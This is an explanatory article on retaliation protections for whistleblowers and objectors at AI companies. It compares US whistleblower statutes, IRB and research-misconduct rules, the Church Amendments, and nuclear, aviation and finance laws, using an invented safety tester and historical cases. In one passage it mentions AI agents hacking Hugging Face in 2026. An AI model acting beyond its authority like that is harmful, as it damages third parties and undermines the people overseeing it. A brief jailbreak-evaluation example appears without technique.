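# Protection from retaliation for whistleblowers and objectors inside AI companies

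## Who are whistleblowers and objectors in an AI company, and what is retaliation?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in their organisation to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report. Employers sometimes punish people for doing this. Because the public may learn of a hazard only when an insider speaks up, legislatures have restricted such punishment. US federal laws protect staff who report hazards in industries including aviation, nuclear power, mining and food production. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) found no federal equivalent for people who work at AI companies. Later that year, California passed SB 53, which covers some of them.

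An objector is a staff member who argues against, declines to approve or refuses to take part in a research or release decision, whether or not they report it. The two groups overlap. A researcher who warns her manager that an experiment is too dangerous is an objector, and she is also a whistleblower if the manager has the power to stop it. A colleague who declines to join the experiment but doesn't report it is only an objector. Whistleblower law developed around reporting, so it fits his case less well.

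Retaliation is adverse treatment, from exclusion to dismissal, imposed because someone objected or reported. Most legal disputes turn on the word "because".

The employers in question are mainly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (California law uses a narrower definition, based on the amount of computing that goes into a model.)

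### What staff know and outsiders do not

Before a company releases a model, only its own staff and the outsiders it lets in can examine it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, third parties test a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it and suitable testing is available. Outsiders also depend on the company for access after an accident. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined internal records of the incident with OpenAI's permission, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

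Governments also have limited means of learning what happens inside AI companies. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, the signatories argued that AI companies had only weak duties to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society, which left staff among the few people able to hold the companies to account. Those duties have since grown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company reports safety incidents to the authorities under laws such as California's. But OpenAI's own teams classify the incidents and determine which meet the legal criteria. If they wrongly class a serious incident as minor, the regulator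 may never hear of it unless an employee speaks up.

Wilson and colleagues add that few people in government agencies have the technical background to understand these systems, which change quickly. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowing uncovers 40% of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5%. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because auditors know what fraud looks like, but nobody has a settled list of the ways a new model can be dangerous. That difference probably makes insiders more important in AI, though the fraud figures are not evidence of this.

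Many of the dangers that AI staff worry about also involve no violation of the law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which the legal research group LawAI wrote before SB 53 passed, gives an example. Internal tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester reports the result to the government. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects people who report violations of a law or regulation, so it doesn't protect the tester unless the release violated one.

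Some statutes avoid this problem by using a different threshold. Illinois protects employees who report in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law, and federal employees have similar protection. In California, SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting certain reports of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, caused in one of the ways it lists.

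### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The board of directors may reverse the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

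These arrangements are changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Other frontier developers have their own procedures.

An OpenAI employee outside this chain can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can object in ordinary research and launch discussions. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team, which may pass the concern to senior leadership, the advisory group or the board's committee. The Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) describes the aim of this review as making sure the right people are deciding with enough information. So Compliance may take no further action if it concludes that the right people have already considered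 the matter, and a tester who still disagrees cannot veto their decision.

### Employment at will and its exceptions

Ruth, an invented safety tester, works for a frontier developer in California. Two weeks before a planned release, she finds that with modest effort she can get the model to help her plan a biological weapon, the same result as in LawAI's example. She thinks the company should not release the model. Her managers have seen the result and believe the safeguards are good enough.

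Ruth is an at-will employee, like most private-sector staff in the United States. Either side can end the employment at any time, for any reason or for none. If the company fires her, she has to find a specific rule that forbids firing someone for that particular reason, because proving that the decision was harsh or foolish is not enough. The rule may come from a statute, a contract or court decisions that bar dismissals contrary to "public policy". A promise in a staff handbook is usually weaker. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns, points out that US technology companies routinely include at-will disclaimers in employment contracts, and that internal policies rarely create rights an employee can enforce.

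A protected activity is an act for which a law or policy forbids retaliation. Whether Ruth's act is protected depends on what she says and whom she tells. The same warning may be protected if she sends it to the state attorney general but not if she sends it to a newspaper.

The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects a reporter who had good grounds for a concern even if it proves mistaken. Ganz and Koch describe this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. Suppose the software scoring Ruth's tests had a fault and the model's instructions would never have worked. She is still protected if a competent tester looking at the same data would also have been worried. Her expertise can also count against her. If any experienced tester would have spotted the fault, her belief looks less reasonable than the same belief in a new recruit.

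### Four things the tester might do

Ruth could raise her concern inside the company, refuse to take part in the release, report to an authority, or tell the press or outside experts. People tend to call all of these whistleblowing, and one person may do all four within two weeks, but each has a different legal status.

**Raising the concern internally.** Ruth tells her manager, then Compliance. California's general statute covers internal reports, but only reports that someone has broken a law or regulation. If the planned release is lawful, she must rely on SB 53, where it applies, or on her company's own policy.

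Her warning is duty speech, meaning a concern raised as part of one's job. According to Ganz and Koch, US states protect duty speech inconsistently, and an employer may argue that a tester who reports a bad result was merely doing her work, not blowing the whistle. Perversely, a web developer who stumbled on the same result might have a stronger claim than the person the company pays to look for it.

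AIWI suggests that speaking up internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and others, which found that more than nine in ten retaliation cases brought against companies under federal law come from people who had reported internally. It is hard to tell from that figure alone whether internal reporting increases the risk. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, nine in ten retaliation cases will come from them even if internal reporting is no riskier than other ways of speaking up.

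**Refusing to take part or approve.** Ruth declines to sign the test report, or to run the last tests before launch. The law on such refusals mostly concerns illegal orders. The usual protections listed by Wilson and colleagues include a ban on retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. OpenAI similarly promises not to punish staff for refusing to participate in misconduct, which it defines as a breach of law, regulation or company policy, or a health and safety risk in the workplace. A lawful release that follows company policy is not misconduct under this definition. Under a policy like that, Ruth would be protected for saying that the model is dangerous but probably not for refusing to work on it, and her employer could treat the refusal as a failure to do her job.

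**Reporting to an authority.** Ruth contacts the state attorney general or a member of Congress. This is closest to the situation whistleblower laws were written for, in which an employee sees a crime and tells the authorities. But she may again have no crime to report, which also affects what she can hand over. LawAI explains that federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may still be able to disclose a finding of substantial risk, which Wilson and colleagues argue is not necessarily a trade secret, even when the testing method is.

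**Telling the press or outside experts** is usually the riskiest course. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect public disclosure at least where the danger is imminent, and say such a provision would be unprecedented in the United States. EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report to an authority led to no appropriate action.

Outside experts are a harder case than journalists because a company may ask its staff to work with a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation with access to its models or records. The question is then whether an employee told the evaluator more than the company had authorised. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote that the company objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI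 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

### What retaliation looks like

Dismissal is the most obvious form of retaliation. Ganz and Koch also count probation, punitive transfers, harassment, cuts to duties or hours, withheld promotions or training, loss of status or benefits, and threats of any of these. OpenAI includes a pattern of intentionally isolating someone. Ruth might stop being invited to the launch meetings, lose access to the model she was testing, or get a review that describes her as difficult to work with. Retaliation can also continue after she leaves the company, if a former manager gives her a bad reference.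 If she is dismissed, she may lose unvested shares and, if she is not a US citizen, her right to stay in the country.

Wilson and colleagues quote one AI worker who, in an anonymous survey, anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. This is one person's guess, not evidence of how often such retaliation happens. But subtle retaliation is harder to prove, because each step has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, since raising a concern should not make an employee immune from criticism. The exclusion also means that Ruth and her manager could agree on every word of her bad review and still disagree about whether it was retaliation.

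The same problem arises when a company gives a reason for firing someone, because that reason may be a pretext, which is a stated reason that hides the real one. Suppose Ruth copied test logs to a personal folder to show them to Compliance, and the company fires her for mishandling data. She did break the rule, but the reason may still be a pretext if other testers do the same every week and nobody minds. Her lawyer would look at how soon after her warning the company acted, how it had treated others, and what managers wrote to each other at the time. Mikita Balesni, another of the three researchers, has called their dismissal "pretextual", which OpenAI denies.

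Employers can also have mixed motives, and a company might be angry about both the warning and the logs. Some whistleblower statutes address this with a contributing-factor test, under which Ruth need only show that her report played some part in the decision. The company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway.

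## How does research oversight protect people who object to a study?

Universities and hospitals have dealt with staff who object to research for much longer than AI companies have. In the United States, a study on people usually needs approval from a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) before it begins. The board can refuse a study or stop one that is under way, but this power does little to protect a nurse who warned the board about the study. Other rules protect some of the people who raise concerns, though they leave large gaps.

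### How an IRB stops a study

Institutional review boards get their powers from the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), a regulation that many federal departments share. It applies to human-subject research that those departments conduct, fund or regulate. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the text as the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

Suppose a university hospital wants to test a new sleeping pill with federal money. The researchers send their plan to the hospital's review board, which has at least five members. At least one must be a non-scientist, and at least one must have no other tie to the hospital. A member with a conflicting interest, such as the doctor running the trial, may answer the board's questions but can take no other part in the review. The trial can go ahead only if a majority of the members present vote for it. If the board refuses,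 it must give its reasons in writing and let the researchers respond. The hospital's director cannot overrule a refusal, although he can block a trial that the board has approved.

After a trial begins, the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and may send someone to watch how the researchers obtain consent. Suppose a research nurse notices that the doctor is enrolling patients who are too ill to understand the consent form. The hospital must have written procedures for promptly reporting serious or continuing noncompliance to the board, hospital officials and the federal government. Once the board knows, it can suspend or end its approval because the researchers are not following its requirements, or if the trial has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects.

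None of these steps protects the nurse's job. The Common Rule requires the hospital to have a procedure for reporting noncompliance, but it does not expressly forbid retaliation against staff who use it. If the doctor has her moved to another ward the following week, she has to look to another law for protection.

Board members have slight protection because the minutes need not show how each of them voted. The minutes must still give the number of votes for and against and summarise any dispute, and colleagues on a committee of five can probably guess who voted which way.

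### Protection for people who report research misconduct

A separate regulation, 42 CFR 93, explicitly bans retaliation. It covers biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service, the part of HHS that includes the National Institutes of Health. HHS revised the regulation in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and institutions must apply the new version to allegations they receive from January 2026.

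The regulation protects complainants, witnesses and the members of committees that investigate an allegation, provided they acted in good faith. Their institution must take "all reasonable and practical steps" to protect their positions and reputations and to prevent retaliation by colleagues. For a complainant, the standard for good faith is again reasonable belief, and she loses the protection if she knew of information that would negate her allegation, or recklessly disregarded it. The institution must also limit who learns her name while the case is open, but this limit ends once it has made a final finding of misconduct.

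Protecting committee members is also useful, because people can make enemies as easily by judging a complaint as by bringing one. The equivalent in an AI company would be to protect both the members of a release committee and the tester who wrote to them.

But research misconduct here means only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The rule protects a statistician who reports that a colleague deleted three deaths from a dataset, but not one who accepts the data and argues that the trial is too dangerous to continue. Most objectors are in the second position, including Ruth, the invented safety tester from the previous section, whose managers accept her results. Even if a similar rule applied to her company, she would have no claim under it unless somebody had altered her results.

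The complaint must also go directly to an official of the institution or of HHS, so a complaint made to a newspaper does not count. HHS leaves existing whistleblower law in place for everything else.

People who commented on the draft worried about retaliation even within this narrow field. One proposal would have required institutions to transcribe every interview, including those in the early stages of a case. Commenters objected that this could discourage people from coming forward, and HHS dropped the requirement for those stages.

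### Pressure on board members

A department head who dislikes an IRB's decisions may pressure its members instead of arguing with the board. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) inspects institutions that volunteer for accreditation. Its *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* (2025) requires them to have a written policy on to whom board members and staff should report undue influence and how the institution will respond. The board's authority must also come from the highest appropriate level of the organisation, and a statement in the board's own policies is not sufficient.

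The threshold for undue influence can be low. *IRB Policy 1.5 Undue Influence* (2022), from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, gives an example. A department chairman tells a review board member that the board has made too many unfavourable decisions about his department's studies. He asks how it reached some of them, and whether reviews could become more favourable. He does not ask the board to reconsider any particular study, but the member should still report him.

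These policies rely on the institution to police itself. Johns Hopkins Medicine lets board members, staff, researchers and study participants report undue influence, and it offers a hotline. Under its *Organization Policy on Allegations of Undue Influence over the JHM IRB* (2025), hotline reports go to two senior officials, which is a problem if the pressure comes from one of them. AAHRPP could not reinstate a dismissed board member, though it could withdraw the institution's accreditation.

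### The right to refuse research work

The Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church, protect people who refuse to take part in certain work on religious or moral grounds. Congress passed the first of them in 1973, after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, to cover abortion and sterilisation. In 1974, Congress extended the protection to research. Both parts are now in the U.S. Code under the heading *Sterilization or abortion*, where most researchers are unlikely to look for their employment rights.

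Two provisions protect people who object to research. The first bars any organisation with an HHS grant or contract for biomedical or behavioural research from discriminating in hiring, promotion or dismissal against "any physician or other health care personnel" who refused to assist in lawful research because of their religious beliefs or moral convictions. The second protects any individual, not only health workers, from having to assist in research against their convictions, but only if HHS funds the research at least in part.

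This is much closer to what an objector needs than the misconduct rule is. It applies even if the research is lawful and an IRB has approved it, and the person refusing does not have to prove that the research is dangerous. However, the refusal must rest on a moral or religious conviction, so a technician who merely thinks an experiment is badly designed has no claim. The law also protects health workers from punishment for having taken part in lawful research, so it does not favour objectors.

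These protections are weakest in their enforcement. Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, an operating-room nurse in New York, had told her hospital in writing that she would not take part in abortions. She alleged that her supervisors compelled her to assist in one in May 2009, and she sued under the Church Amendments. In *Cenzon-DeCarlo v. Mount Sinai Hospital* (reproduced on FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that she could not sue under that law. The judges reasoned that even if Congress had given her a right, nothing showed that it had meant to let individuals sue over it. The court did not decide whether her account was true, and it left her free to pursue claims under state law.

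Her case concerned abortion, but the rule for health workers who refuse research is in the same subsection and uses almost the same words, so a researcher would probably get the same answer. The researcher could complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights. According to HHS, that office coordinates such complaints with whichever part of the department funds the employer. Any action then depends on the government. Betz's *Private Right of Inaction* (2024), a law review article on the amendments, describes the effort to enforce them as a "decades-long struggle" in its subtitle.

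### Peter Buxtun and the Tuskegee study

Peter Buxtun interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco in the 1960s. He learned that since 1932 the agency had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure.

Peter Buxtun, an employee of the US Public Health Service, objected in writing to its Tuskegee syphilis study in 1966. His superiors summoned him to a meeting and rebuked him. He left to study law and wrote again in 1968. The agency convened a panel of experts, which decided in 1969 that the study should continue. In 1972 Buxtun took the story to the Associated Press, which published it that July. The government ended the study within months, and a federal advisory panel found it ethically unjustified.

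Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which laid the foundation for today's IRBs and added research to the Church Amendments. A board could now stop a study like Tuskegee, and staff could refuse to work on it. Neither reform covered what Buxtun had done. He was not working on the study, so he had nothing to refuse, and he did not accuse anyone of faking data. A federal employee in his position today would rely on the "substantial and specific danger" protection in general whistleblower law.

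### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, had a review board's support but still spent years in a dispute. She was testing deferiprone, a drug for patients whose regular blood transfusions overload their organs with iron. The manufacturer, Apotex, sponsored her two trials. The fullest account is *The Olivieri Report*, which a committee of inquiry wrote for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) in 2001.

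In early 1996, Olivieri found signs in one trial that the drug was losing its effect, which would let iron damage the patients' organs. Apotex disputed this. The hospital's research ethics board, the Canadian equivalent of an IRB, agreed that she had to tell the patients, and its chair directed her to do so. On 24 May 1996, Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else.

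Until that day, the system had worked as intended. An investigator had found a risk, and the board had backed her. But the board had authority only over research, which Apotex had ended. Some patients kept taking the drug under an emergency access scheme that the board had no authority over.

The contracts did not help her either. Apotex could end either trial at any time. One contract also let Apotex control the data until a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. The contract for the trial in which she found the risk had no such clause, but Apotex sent its warnings anyway.

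In February 1997, she identified a second danger, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and told her patients and the regulators despite further warnings not to. The committee found that neither the hospital nor the university gave her effective support until early 1999. During much of that time, the university was negotiating a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex towards a new research centre. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, provided her with lawyers for the first two years. Without that help, she might have had to spend her savings on lawyers to protect her patients.

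The hospital removed her as director of her programme. In April 2000 it referred her to Ontario's medical regulator and held a press conference to announce the referral. Meanwhile Gideon Koren, the colleague who had negotiated the arrangement with Apotex and kept receiving its research funding, sent anonymous letters disparaging her and three of her supporters. The regulator later reprimanded him, as CAUT reported in *Koren Reprimanded by Ontario College of Physicians & Surgeons*.

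Two inquiries reached opposite conclusions about Olivieri's conduct. The hospital commissioned the first in 1998 from Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba. Olivieri and her supporters declined to take part after a dispute over how the hospital set it up. Naimark criticised her for not telling the ethics board promptly about the liver danger, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Drug Trials Controversy*. The chairman of the hospital's board said the review found no evidence that management ever compromised patient safety, as Shuchman reported in *Independent review adds to controversy at Sick Kids*. The CAUT committee, which conducted the other inquiry, replied that Olivieri had no duty to report to the ethics board at that point because her patients were no longer in a trial.

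The regulator's decision is better evidence than the inquiry CAUT commissioned, because CAUT represents academics and might be expected to side with Olivieri, whereas the hospital itself had chosen to take the case to the regulator. CAUT's *College Vindicates Olivieri, Rejects HSC's Allegations* reports that the regulator cleared her in December 2001 and called her advice that patients undergo liver biopsies "not only reasonable, but commendable in the circumstances".

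The American rules probably would not have helped her much. Apotex called the dispute a scientific disagreement, and the misconduct rule excludes differences of opinion. That rule also defines retaliation as an act by the institution or its members, which leaves out a sponsor's threat to sue. The Church Amendments would have let her refuse to give patients the drug as part of a study, but she wanted to warn them about it.

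### The Markingson critics at Minnesota

The Markingson case shows that objections can fail to prevent harm even when they are hard to dismiss. In late 2003, researchers at the University of Minnesota enrolled Dan Markingson, a young man with psychosis, in an AstraZeneca-funded trial of antipsychotic drugs. He was under a court order to follow his treatment plan or risk commitment to an institution, which raised doubts about whether he could freely consent. His mother, Mary Weiss, repeatedly warned the researchers that he was getting worse. He killed himself in May 2004.

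An IRB had approved the trial, and the university said for years that earlier reviews had found no fault. Two of its own bioethicists, Carl Elliott and Leigh Turner, campaigned for an independent investigation. In 2015, Minnesota's Legislative Auditor reported serious ethical problems and numerous conflicts of interest in the case, and criticised university leaders for misleading statements about the earlier reviews. He did not conclude that the trial had caused the death. The university suspended enrolment in its psychiatric drug trials.

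Elliott has described hostility from colleagues, but he kept his job. He was a professor with tenure, which gave him protection that the research rules did not provide. Few people at an AI company have comparable protection.

### What carries over to an AI company

Most of these rules apply to an institution because it receives federal money. HHS can release research funds only to institutions that have promised to follow the misconduct rule, and a university that depends on grants has to keep that promise. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers. If one of them accepted an HHS grant for a medical study, it would have to protect staff who reported faked data in that study, because the misconduct rule also covers industrial laboratories. This would not help Ruth, whose tests are unrelated to the grant. A government could put similar conditions in its contracts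 with AI companies, but a company that did not need the contract could turn it down.

The focus on human subjects is a bigger obstacle. When Ruth asks a model for help with a biological weapon, her test has no human subject. If her company instead recruited students to see whether the model makes them better at laboratory work, the students would be human subjects, and an IRB could ask whether they had consented and whether the laboratory was safe. But under the Common Rule, a board should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so the danger that a terrorist might later use the same model is outside its remit. The rule also covers only work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so the company could argue that the exercise is product testing and is not covered.

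Some scholars have proposed review boards with a broader scope. In 2013 the legal scholar Ryan Calo suggested "consumer subject review boards", which would examine companies' experiments on their own customers. These boards would not depend on federal funding, but they would still consider only the people in the experiment. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford University went further in 2021 with an Ethics and Society Review for AI research. Applicants for a university grant had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A faculty panel discussed the plan with them, and the university withheld the money until they completed the process. In a small survey after the first year, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design.

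That result shows that researchers will tolerate such a review and sometimes change their plans, but not that the panel could stop a dangerous project whose leaders were determined to continue. The panel's leverage also depended on a grant that could be withheld, and a company that funds its own research has no grant to lose. A similar board there would have to get its power from legislation or the company's own governing documents.

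AI companies could copy the independent veto more directly. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, whereas a hospital director cannot approve a trial that the IRB has refused. If Ruth's company had such a board, she would have to persuade a majority of its members, and her managers could not overrule them. Choosing the members would be difficult, because an employee whose shares will rise if the model launches on time arguably has a conflict of interest, and excluding every such employee would leave few insiders who understand the model. The Common Rule requires institutions to record whether a board member is a stockholder, but does not automatically disqualify stockholders. Olivieri's case also suggests that the veto would have to cover more than research, or a company could avoid it by declaring the research finished and calling the rest a product.

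None of this would protect Ruth herself, because she could lose her job for alerting a board even if the board has a veto. The Church Amendments offer a better model for protecting her. A similar law for AI would let her refuse to work on a release she thought was wrong, even if the release was lawful and followed company policy. In most cases, the company would give the work to another tester. On a small team, though, a few specialists could hold up a launch by refusing together, and employers might object to the law for that reason.

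## How do nuclear power, aviation and finance protect staff who dissent?

Congress wrote protection against retaliation into the laws that govern nuclear power, aviation and finance, so the protection does not depend on a federal grant. Most of these laws protect a worker who warns her manager as well as one who goes to the government. But they mainly protect reports that someone has broken a rule. An engineer who thinks a lawful design is too dangerous needs other protection, and the nuclear regulator has tried a few ways to provide it.

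### Who and what the laws protect

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers companies that hold or have applied for a nuclear licence, their contractors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates retaliation complaints for the Department of Labor, publishes the text as *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. The text bars an employer from punishing a worker for telling the employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, or for testifying or helping in a proceeding to enforce that law. A worker may also refuse to do something illegal, but only after telling the employer what is illegal about it.

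The law separates a nuclear whistleblower's employment dispute from the question of whether the plant is safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not delay action on a serious hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the Department of Labor finds no retaliation, the NRC may not consider that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists. This is sensible, because a company can have a good reason to fire someone whose safety concern is correct.

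The NRC also has its own rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7. The agency cannot give a worker her job back, but it can fine the company or act against its licence. It extended the fines to contractors (NRC, 2007). The rule also bars employment agreements that would discourage a worker from reporting to the NRC, including settlements of retaliation complaints (NRC, 2011).

The aviation law, AIR21, covered airlines and their contractors when Congress passed it in 2000. Congress added aircraft manufacturers and designers in December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. As OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* sets out, the law protects people who tell their employer or the federal government about an alleged violation of aviation safety law, or of any "order, regulation, or standard" of the Federal Aviation Administration.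 The statute does not mention refusing work, but OSHA treats a refusal as protected if the worker reasonably believes the task would make her break a safety rule, according to its fact sheet for workers, *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*.

The first of finance's two main laws is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting fraud at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 covers companies with publicly traded securities, along with their contractors and many of their subsidiaries. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be fraud against shareholders, a breach of securities rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. She can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, no contract can waive these rights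 or force her to take a dispute over them to private arbitration.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a second protection for people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover an employee who has reported only to her employer. A trader who expects retaliation therefore has a reason to contact the SEC before telling her company's compliance department.

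| Law | Where to complain | Deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 211 (nuclear) | Department of Labor, then federal court if there is no final decision within a year | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs, and possibly compensation for other losses |
| AIR21 (aviation) | Department of Labor | 90 days | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation for other losses, legal costs |
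| Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley (finance) | Department of Labor, then federal court, with a jury, if there is no final decision within 180 days | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank (finance) | Federal court | Six years, or three years after learning the key facts, with a limit of ten years | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, legal costs |

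The aviation deadline is short for someone who has just lost her job and may not know that the law exists. (Nuclear employers must display section 211 prominently in the workplace.) But AIR21 can get her back to work quickly. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe her complaint, the Department of Labor issues a preliminary reinstatement order, which stays in force while the employer contests it. Speed would matter to Ruth, the invented AI safety tester, because two years after the model's release would be too late to argue against releasing it.

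### Paying whistleblowers

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), Dodd-Frank also requires the agency to pay eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties if their original information leads to a successful case with penalties over $1 million. On a $20 million penalty, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, which could compensate someone whose career ended because they reported.

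The SEC's payments to whistleblowers vary greatly from year to year. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, compared with $255 million in 2024 and $600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. One or two very large cases can account for much of a year's total, so these figures alone don't show that the SEC has become less generous.

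The SEC pays an award only after it has won its case, so the whistleblower gets no money from it in the meantime. The award is also 10% to 30% of the penalty, so if Ruth reported a dangerous but lawful release, there would be no fine and she would receive nothing. A similar programme for AI would work only to the extent that the law already punished the conduct insiders reported.

The same problem affects the protections against dismissal, though it is less serious in a nuclear plant than it would be in an AI company. A nuclear licence comes with detailed technical requirements, so an engineer who is worried about a valve can often find one that the plant has breached. AI companies have far fewer such rules. If Congress copied section 211 for AI without also writing safety rules, the new law would protect few of the warnings that matter most.

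### How the contributing-factor test works

Many dismissed whistleblowers have also done something wrong, or at least something a manager can describe as wrong. The nuclear law, AIR21 and section 806 deal with this through the contributing-factor test, which Dodd-Frank's protection does not include. Congress added the test to the nuclear law in 1992, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*, and the wording in section 806 comes from AIR21.

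Suppose Daniel, an engineer at a nuclear plant, emails his manager to say that the plant has skipped a required valve test. A month later, an audit finds that he copied maintenance records to his own laptop, which company policy forbids. The company fires him. His file contains the email, the audit report and a note from the manager: "Clear breach of policy. He has also been difficult about the valves." In the previous two years, the company caught three other engineers copying records. It fired one and gave the others written warnings.

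Under an ordinary "but for" test, Daniel must prove that he would probably still have his job if he had never mentioned the valves. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court held that retaliation claims under the main federal law against workplace discrimination require this proof. The manager's note helps Daniel, but he did break the policy, and the company has fired someone for that before. Daniel loses if the jurors think there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired him anyway, even if they are certain that the manager resented his email.

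Under the contributing-factor test, Daniel must first show that his email probably played some part in the decision. The note is good evidence of that, but without it he could rely on circumstantial evidence. The Department of Energy describes a 2001 case at one of its contractors in which an investigator, applying a similar test, relied on the short time between an employee's disclosures and her dismissal, and on her managers' open hostility to what she had done.

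The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired Daniel without the email. Courts don't define this standard as a percentage, but it is well above "more likely than not", so a 60% likelihood is not enough. Daniel therefore wins on the same evidence that lost him the case under the "but for" test.

If the company had fired all three of the other engineers, the jurors might be 95% sure that it would have fired Daniel too. He would then lose under either test and get no compensation, even though the note shows that his email counted against him. Similarly, under the NRC's rule, protected activity does not automatically make an employee immune from discipline for legitimate reasons.

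So the test mostly changes the result when the company's reason is plausible but not compelling. I expect many real disputes to be of this kind, because a company that searches an employee's records for a breach has a fair chance of finding one.

The test also puts the burden of proof on the side that has the evidence. Daniel may not know how the company treated the other three engineers, but the company can look it up. If it kept poor records or enforced the policy inconsistently, it will struggle to prove what it would have done. Employers may reasonably object that this makes it risky to dismiss a bad employee who has recently raised a concern. They can reduce that risk by enforcing their policies consistently before anyone raises one.

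### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports. According to the Supreme Court's official summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), reproduced on Justia, the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review.

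UBS fired Murray in February 2012. The bank said he was one of thousands it laid off after a $2.3 billion loss at a London trading desk (Stempel and Luthi, *UBS règle un litige de longue date avec un dénonciateur à New York*, Reuters). Murray sued under section 806, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

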